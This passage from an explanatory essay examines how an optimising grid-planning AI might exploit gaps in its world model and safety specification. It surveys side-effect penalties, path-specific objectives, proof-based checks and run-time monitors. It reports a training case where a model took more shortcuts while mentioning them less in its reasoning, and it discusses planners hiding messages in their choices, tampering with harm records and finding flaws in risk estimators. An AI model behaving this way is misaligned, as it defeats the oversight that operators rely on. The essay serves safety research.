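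The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it directly counters the incentive to acquire resources. The 2019 paper reports cautious but effective behaviour in small simulated worlds, even with randomly generated auxiliary goals, and Turner's thesis extends the result to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Overman and Bayati note that designers must compute the best possible score on every auxiliary goal, have no principled way to set λ, and get no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They propose raising λ after each observed failure and lowering it after safe actions. This suits minor faults better than blackouts, because λ rises only after a failure has occurred.

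Delegation is a more serious weakness, because the penalty measures only what the planner itself could achieve. If a schedule starts a trading agent that buys up demand and takes no further instructions, the agent may affect the market greatly while the planner's own scores on the auxiliary goals barely change.

*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), counts only lost options. The reachability of a state x from a state s, written R(s; x), is close to 1 if the agent can get there quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty compares the state s that the agent has produced with the state s′ that would have followed from doing nothing:

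penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)).

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it incurs a high penalty, while moving the vase incurs almost none. However, if the penalty compares the present with the starting state, an agent has a reason to stop other people from making irreversible changes, because it is penalised for those too. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided such bad incentives, and simpler versions did not.

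With that comparison, the penalty gives the planner no reason to cancel a harmful contract it has already signed, because doing nothing means keeping it. A gap that matters more for the loophole argument is that relative reachability penalises lost options but ignores new ones. Gaining control of a market takes few options away from the planner and adds many, so the penalty would stop a schedule that wrecks a transformer more reliably than one that corners flexible demand.

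### Savings that earn no credit

Where engineers can name the thing they want a planner to leave alone, they don't have to penalise changes to it. They can remove the benefit. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. One of their examples is the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid anyone to influence on purpose. The agent's score for action a becomes

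U(a, Z_ā),

the utility of a calculated as if the delicate part, Z, had developed as it would have under a default action, ā. In the causal diagrams that earlier defined an instrumental control incentive, this cuts every path from the decision through Z to the utility.

In a small example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it walks the long way. If the person falls in by accident, this second agent takes the short path.

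Suppose a planner can rent control of a region's flexible demand for £30,000 and save £50,000 by using it to move prices. If engineers treat prices as delicate and fix them at the level expected under a default schedule, the score still counts the rent but not the saving. The planner then has no incentive to rent control, however large the real saving would be.

The method removes only the incentive to influence the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulation of a service that recommends articles, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed this change with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster. Safety therefore also requires that the delicate part be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing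 it rarely harm it. Power markets may not meet this condition, because a planner with no incentive to move prices can still move them a long way by buying a lot of cheap power.

Engineers also have to work out what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues explain that beyond a single step, no experiment can identify this without further assumptions, so engineers have to simulate the whole system.

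### Effects that the model misses

That simulation is the world model, or something very like it, and the penalties on side effects depend on it too. If the model wrongly lists every home battery as full, a schedule that relies on empty ones appears to change nothing, so its penalty is close to zero and gives no protection.

Selection can make this worse because of the optimizer's curse: a planner penalised for predicted effects will favour plans whose effects the model underestimates. Making the penalty stricter by raising λ strengthens this preference.

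But a penalty can work with less detailed predictions from the model than the safety check needs. Even if engineers don't know how traders would respond to a regional purchase of demand, their model may correctly predict that the response would be large. Penalties are most useful against specification gaps, such as those that let a schedule take control of prices without breaking any voltage rule. They help against model errors only if the model is roughly right about the size of an effect when it is wrong about the details.

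The quantilizer's bound doesn't have this weakness, because it holds however badly the world model ranks the plans. A bad ranking may waste the operator's money, but it can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The distance penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues can be calculated exactly if engineers compare distributions of plans, but it depends on predictions if they compare the situations that plans lead to.

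### One solution, or only a few bits of choice

A planner can also do harm by how it chooses among equally acceptable plans. If 1,024 schedules meet every requirement, choosing one of them carries ten bits of information, and a capable AI could use those bits to pass a hidden message or to select a schedule with an effect nobody has looked for. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where such a proof is too difficult, engineers could cap the *entropy* of the choice, roughly the number of bits it carries.

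Requiring proof that a plan is unique does little against loopholes of the kind considered here. The cheapest schedule that passes the check is probably unique already, and in the example it is harmful 17% of the time. The proof would show that the planner had no alternative, but the danger came from asking for the cheapest schedule, not from the planner's freedom to choose among answers.

A cap on information does more when it applies to draws from a trusted distribution. Suppose engineers draw eight schedules from the plans that pass and let the planner choose one, which is a choice of three bits. In the example, the chance that any of the eight is harmful is at most 0.7%, so even a planner that deliberately picks the worst one causes harm at most 0.7% of the time. A choice of n bits multiplies the risk by at most 2ⁿ, about the same as quantilizing with a q of 1/2ⁿ. As with quantilizing,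 the risk grows when the choice is repeated. A planner that answers or declines every half hour has up to 17,520 bits in a year.

All these methods require the operator to control how the planner searches or what it scores. An early version of Dalrymple's proposal for verified AI instead had an untrusted AI look for a plan that provably works in every one of a set of world models. Dalrymple hoped that any harmful plan would fail in at least one of those models, while some reasonable plans would succeed in all of them. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the theorems about cheap lunches, objected that an AI able to find such a plan would also put adversarial pressure on the theorem.

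Soares added that, if the idea works, there should be a toy example in which the only plans that satisfy the theorem come from a new and "somehow more mild" kind of optimisation, different from both searching for improvements on the current option and accepting anything good enough. He reported that Dalrymple agreed such an example should be possible and had it on a list of things to demonstrate. With such a theorem, an operator would not need to know how the planner had searched, because an extreme plan would fail the proof however it was produced.

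## Can the model and the specification be made safe to search against?

An operator who doesn't change the planner's search has to rely on improving the world model and the safety specification. The simplest way to improve them is to fix each loophole after it turns up.

### Repairing one loophole at a time

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why such repairs may not last. If a new rule forbids the planner's highest-ranked plan, the next-ranked plan may be a very similar one that falls just outside the rule. The article imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. Once it is capable enough to consider giving people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that. Its later plans are to give them cocaine, to invent a drug that isn't on any list, and to pay other people to administer heroin. After each repair, it behaves well until it becomes more capable and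 has new options. By the time it thinks of making human brains produce their own opiates, the programmers can no longer change its goals.

Grid engineers might go through something similar. If they forbid the planner from buying more than 5% of a region's flexible demand, it can rent it instead. If they also forbid renting, it can pay a trading firm to hold the contracts. Each plan saves slightly less than the one before, but still more than any modest schedule.

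Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions:

- The AI chooses plans for their consequences, or searches in some other way that leads from a blocked plan to a similar one with the same advantages.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the similar plans. Noughts and crosses is simple enough to rule out a second square that works almost like the centre, but a ban on heroin leaves many other chemicals.
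- The AI has no exact definition of what people value in the domain. Chess is rich too, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep correcting its idea of a good position.

A checked planner meets the first condition by design, but whether it meets the other two depends on the rule. Market power is much harder to define than a voltage limit, which engineers can state exactly and which leaves no similar plan that obeys the limit's wording but defeats its purpose.

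Repairs can work when there are few loopholes. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, four harmful and 20 safe far-reaching plans passed the check, so a planner that picked among them did harm 17% of the time. That rate falls to 13% if engineers remove one harmful plan, 9% if they remove two, and zero if they remove all four. But they have to recognise each harmful plan, possibly after it has run, and a more capable planner may add new plans to the list.

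Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Arbital that the problem is mainly an objection to designs in which an AI pursues an explicitly defined goal. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach looked doomed. Yudkowsky answered that even Christiano's preferred alternative, an AI that acts as its overseers would approve, would probably involve maximising over a rich set of options somewhere. Whoever is right about AI in general, a planner that looks for the cheapest schedule under written rules is close to the design Christiano rejected. The best argument for such a planner is that some rules for a grid can be far more exact than a list of forbidden ways to make people happy.

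### A penalty on written reasoning

A case from Google shows how a penalty can remove the visible signs of a behaviour without stopping the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

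Over the run, the model's reasoning contained terms related to shortcuts 61% less often. But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would have been 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the terms stayed about as frequent, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often.

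As in Yudkowsky's pattern, a penalty on one form of a behaviour was followed by growth in a related form that escaped the penalty. But Yudkowsky describes a planner that compares its options and takes the best one still open, and new options appear because the planner has become more capable. Google's figures don't show that the model compared options or meant to hide its shortcuts. Training may simply have made certain words less likely. Another difference is that the penalty on the reasoning wasn't a deliberate repair.

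If a verifier relies on the planner's own explanation of its schedule, training the planner on the verifier's rejections may improve the explanations while the schedules get worse. A verifier that works out the effects from the schedule itself avoids this problem.

### Permitting only familiar kinds of plan

Yudkowsky suggests listing what the AI may do rather than what it may not. A harmful plan can get through if someone forgets to forbid it. With a list of permitted plans, an omission only costs money. Researchers testing AlphaEvolve fixed their leaking oracle this way, by permitting only yes-or-no answers.

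A list of individual plans would be too short to be useful, so engineers have to generalise from examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives a numerical example in which someone accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19, and rejects 4, 14 and 28. The rule "all odd numbers" fits these answers but also admits 1,001. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more cautious, and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" is stricter again. Accepting only the four listed numbers is the most cautious option, but it doesn't generalise at all.

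Engineers might permit any schedule in which each power station, battery and contract stays within the range of past operation. This would exclude buying up a region's demand in one step, but it would still allow new combinations of familiar actions, like the ones that failed in the robot-arm experiment described earlier. Ten devices with ten permitted settings each have ten billion possible combinations, while ten years of daily schedules provide at most 3,650 examples. According to Arbital, a strong search may also single out any flaw in the definition of "conservative".

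A list of permitted items works best when people can approve each item separately. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot produce dangerous sequences. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, so the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. That is far easier to prove, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe.

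### A temperature limit

A list of permitted plans narrows the search, whereas a *sound overapproximation* changes the predictions and can leave the search as wide as before. It includes every outcome that can occur, so it can err only by being too cautious. Ammann distinguishes accuracy from exactness. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50°C can be accurate without giving the exact temperature.

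Suppose a transformer must stay below 105°C. Its temperature is the air temperature plus a rise proportional to the square of the load. The engineers' best guess for tomorrow is that the air will be at 27°C and full load will add 54°C. The transformer could then carry 120% of full load, because 27 + 54 × 1.2² is about 104.8. If loading it more heavily saves money, a planner that searches for the cheapest schedule will load it to 120%. But if the air is actually at 30°C and full load adds 60°C, the transformer will reach 116°C at that load.

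A more cautious model gives only ranges, with air temperature between 20°C and 35°C and a temperature rise at full load between 50°C and 65°C. At 120% load, the temperature could be anywhere from 92°C to 129°C, so the proof fails. The highest load for which the proof succeeds is a little over 103%. The planner will push the load to this limit too, but that is safe as long as the true values lie within the ranges.

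If the model is sound and the verifier is correct, the model error e(x) is never positive, so its average over the planner's choices cannot be positive either, whichever plans the planner favours. This is the most complete answer to the loophole argument for model errors. It does not address specification gaps, because even a perfectly sound prediction of the transformer's temperature gives no information about market power.

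### When the ranges are wrong or too wide

Soundness has to hold for unusual plans as well. Suppose the engineers took the range of 50°C to 65°C from years of records during which the transformer's cooling pumps were always running. A planner that can save electricity by switching the pumps off might submit a schedule under which full load adds 90°C. Every past schedule fits the range, so checking it against the records would not reveal the mistake. The third premise of the loophole argument, that models are least accurate for far-reaching plans, applies to ranges as much as to single predictions.

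Software is harder still, because one unusual input can change its behaviour completely. Suppose the pump controller has an undiscovered flaw that makes it shut down if it receives two commands in the same millisecond. A model in which the controller always obeys is then unsound, and widening the temperature range only helps if the range happens to include the temperatures a transformer reaches without pumps. Engineers could prove that the controller has no such flaws, but they would have to do the same for every other device that a schedule can affect. Alternatively, the model could allow for any behaviour after an untested sequence of commands. The verifier would then only need to show that this schedule cannot trigger a flaw, so in practice the schedule would be limited to a list of permitted commands.

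A model can also be so cautious that it is useless. If it allows for every home battery being empty, the operator can't count battery contracts as backup power and has to keep paying for part-loaded power stations. Better data might support a guarantee that at least 40% of the stored energy is always available, and the operator could then count the contracts as some backup power.

Ammann gives an example from biology. Predicting exactly how a virus will affect someone would require an impossible amount of computation. But she argues that one could guarantee it won't infect humans by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and checking that no pair lets the virus in. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Even this test depends on knowing every way a virus can enter a cell, which is the same kind of assumption as the one about the cooling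 pumps.

### Guarantees about the physical world

Ammann wrote her post partly to answer Hatfield-Dodds and another critic, Andrew Dickson. Dickson argues that proofs apply at best to simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of the world. For example, when NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers had a formal guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson adds that proofs about physical systems would require very detailed data about their starting conditions.

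Ammann accepts that a model is never a perfect copy of the world, but denies that useful guarantees require one. A model that uses ranges of values doesn't need exact starting conditions, just as the transformer proof doesn't need tomorrow's exact air temperature. Dickson also thinks that supporters want to guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson online, points out that a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

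Hatfield-Dodds puts the objection differently in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model, a specification and a verifier only move the safety problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so people can inspect them.

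Moving the problem helps if the new version is easier. It is easier for the transformer, because engineers can measure how it heats up and add a margin. That is much less clear for the reactions of traders and regulators. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than a certain number of bits can manipulate people, but admitted that nobody has a good value for that limit and that an AI could also convey information through how quickly it answers.

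Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that sound models could be cautious and still useful, then called the approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that less than a year had passed since the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, and that ARIA and others were funding projects that should serve as tests. ARIA has since dropped its planned call for applications in physical infrastructure, which might have produced a convincing test on a power grid.

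Dickson also argues that AI helps more with proofs than with the modelling and specification that come first, and that it may become good enough at these earlier steps only when it is already too dangerous. Ammann expects narrow AI assistants to draft models, suggest corrections and find surprising consequences of a specification, while people audit the results. She doesn't want to automate the work completely, because an assistant's mistakes or hidden aims could then end up in the model.

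The other is that a proof about a machine may not apply to the machine actually in use. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These could show that a generator runs the approved software, but not necessarily that its protection settings are correct. In the Iberian blackout, many generators had settings that differed from the official requirements.

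### Penalties for uncertainty

Where engineers cannot justify firm ranges, they can at least make the check stricter for plans whose effects the model predicts poorly. One common way to estimate this is to build several models from different samples of the data and measure how much they disagree. The verifier could then require that

p̂(x) + k · s(x)

stay below the limit, where p̂(x) is the models' average estimate of the risk, s(x) is the standard deviation of their estimates, and k sets how cautious the check is. The planner's objective can include a similar penalty, so that uncertain savings count for less.

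Suppose the limit is 10 in 100,000 and there are five models. For a modest schedule, they estimate risks of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 in 100,000. For a regional purchase of flexible demand, they estimate 1, 2, 1, 25 and 3. The purchase would pass if judged by its average of 6.4, but with k set at 2 it scores 25 and fails. The modest schedule scores 2 and passes.

The penalty detects only disagreement among the models. If all five learned from records that count every home battery as full, their predictions will share that error and the penalty will miss it.

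Yudkowsky's more general objection, given on Arbital, is that the penalty works only if estimated uncertainty is high wherever the real error is large, and a strong search will find the places where it isn't. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to the estimate of uncertainty. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, likewise argues that proving safety in an open world would require a perfect measure of one's own uncertainty.

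Yudkowsky also describes a case in which learning makes an AI less safe. Suppose the AI's formal goal is slightly wrong. While the AI is unsure what the goal implies, it treats human protests as evidence and acts cautiously. Once it has worked that out, it no longer has any uncertainty to make it cautious, and the goal is still wrong. The equivalent in a grid planner would be a gap in the specification. As market data accumulate, the models agree more closely about the effects of a regional purchase and the penalty shrinks, but the specification still doesn't mention market power.

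According to Arbital, making the AI uncertain enough that it never underestimates the danger might stop it from acting at all. Developers would then be tempted to switch off this caution in cases that seemed safe, and the search would look for flaws in how they had defined those cases.

### A bound from cautious hypotheses

Averaging over models hides a danger that only one of them predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead use the most pessimistic plausible model. They compare this to a committee whose members each hold a different theory. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the member who predicts the most harm still considers an action safe enough, the member with the correct theory must as well.

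The method weights each theory by its probability given the data so far. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts.

Suppose three theories of the power market have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and put the probability that a regional purchase causes harm at 0.001%, 0.01% and 5%, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.05%, so the purchase would pass a limit of 1%. If α is 0.4%, the method keeps all three theories, uses the 5% estimate and rejects the purchase. If α is 2%, it drops the third theory, and the purchase passes.

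The guarantee depends on keeping the true theory. As data come in, the true theory's weight can fall by bad luck, but it is unlikely ever to fall very far. If it starts at 10%, the chance that it ever drops to 0.5% is at most 5%. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times its starting value. So if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method always keeps that theory, and the highest predicted risk is at least as high as the real one. The data need not be independent, so the bound can hold even though the system's own actions affect what it observes. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data, which is that after enough observations it suffices to use the single theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm.

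The bound answers an important part of Yudkowsky's objection. A method that is right about each plan 99.9% of the time may still be wrong about 1,000 plans in a million, and a planner can search for those. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every action at every time simultaneously. When it holds, even a harder search cannot find an action whose risk it understates.

That protection holds only if the true theory is among the candidates from the start and α is small enough for that theory's starting weight, which nobody knows. If the weight is one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below one in 20 million, and the method may have to keep a huge number of theories. The theories must also define harm correctly, or the bound will have the same specification gaps they do.

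In practice, a neural network would probably have to estimate the weights and look for the most pessimistic theory. If it missed that theory for some action, the method would understate that action's risk, and the planner might find such actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". The mathematics therefore rules out Yudkowsky's objection only if the calculation is exact.

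A small experiment showed that a very cautious safeguard can keep an agent from earning much reward. The agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and if a reward exceeded a threshold, an explosion killed the agent and ended the game. There were 1,024 equally weighted theories at the start, so a guarantee with 95% confidence required an α below about one in 20,000. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the safeguard rarely intervened and the agent often died.

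Another result from the experiment bears on the random-hit assumption. With a large α, the method still overestimated risk quite often across all actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Its overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions, so an engineer who looked only at how often it overestimated risk would have trusted it too much.

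Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory might be that the system records harm when it occurs, and another that harm is whatever the system records. Both fit the data equally well as long as recording works properly. If α is small enough, the method will probably keep both theories, and the safeguard can then block the first tampering attempt, provided the true theory counts tampering as harmful. After a successful attempt, the data would fit the wrong theory better.

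### Monitoring and taking over

A run-time monitor can still catch a model error while the plan is running and hand over to the backup controller. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaved differently and switch controllers.

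Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. Still, "guaranteed" seems a strong word for a system that needs such a backup. Another participant in the discussion compares the approach to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and concludes that the name is a misnomer.

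For the overloaded transformer, a monitor would probably work well. Suppose the transformer starts at 60°C and closes about 63% of the remaining gap to its final temperature every three hours. The planner's model predicts that it will level off at just under 105°C, but its actual final temperature would be 116°C. The measured temperature is 3°C above the prediction after about 54 minutes and reaches the limit after nearly five hours, so the backup controller has about four hours to reduce the load.

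Voltage problems can leave much less time to respond. Automatic load shedding could not stop the Iberian blackout, for example. A monitor helps only if there is time to detect the error, switch controllers and restore safe conditions before the system fails. The recoverability check in the black-box simplex architecture is supposed to ensure this, but it also relies on a model. If that model omits the settings at which generators disconnect, the check may pass when the system can no longer recover.

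Some errors produce no warning. Home batteries that are empty but listed as full look normal until the operator needs them. Engineers correct the model when errors show up early, but hidden errors stay in it, and a planner that searches for cheap schedules may come to rely on them.

A monitor that compares measurements with predictions also misses specification gaps. If the world model correctly predicts that a purchase will give the operator control of regional prices, the measurements match the prediction and the backup controller never takes over. Engineers could also have the monitor track market shares, but the contracts might already be binding by the time it raised an alarm.
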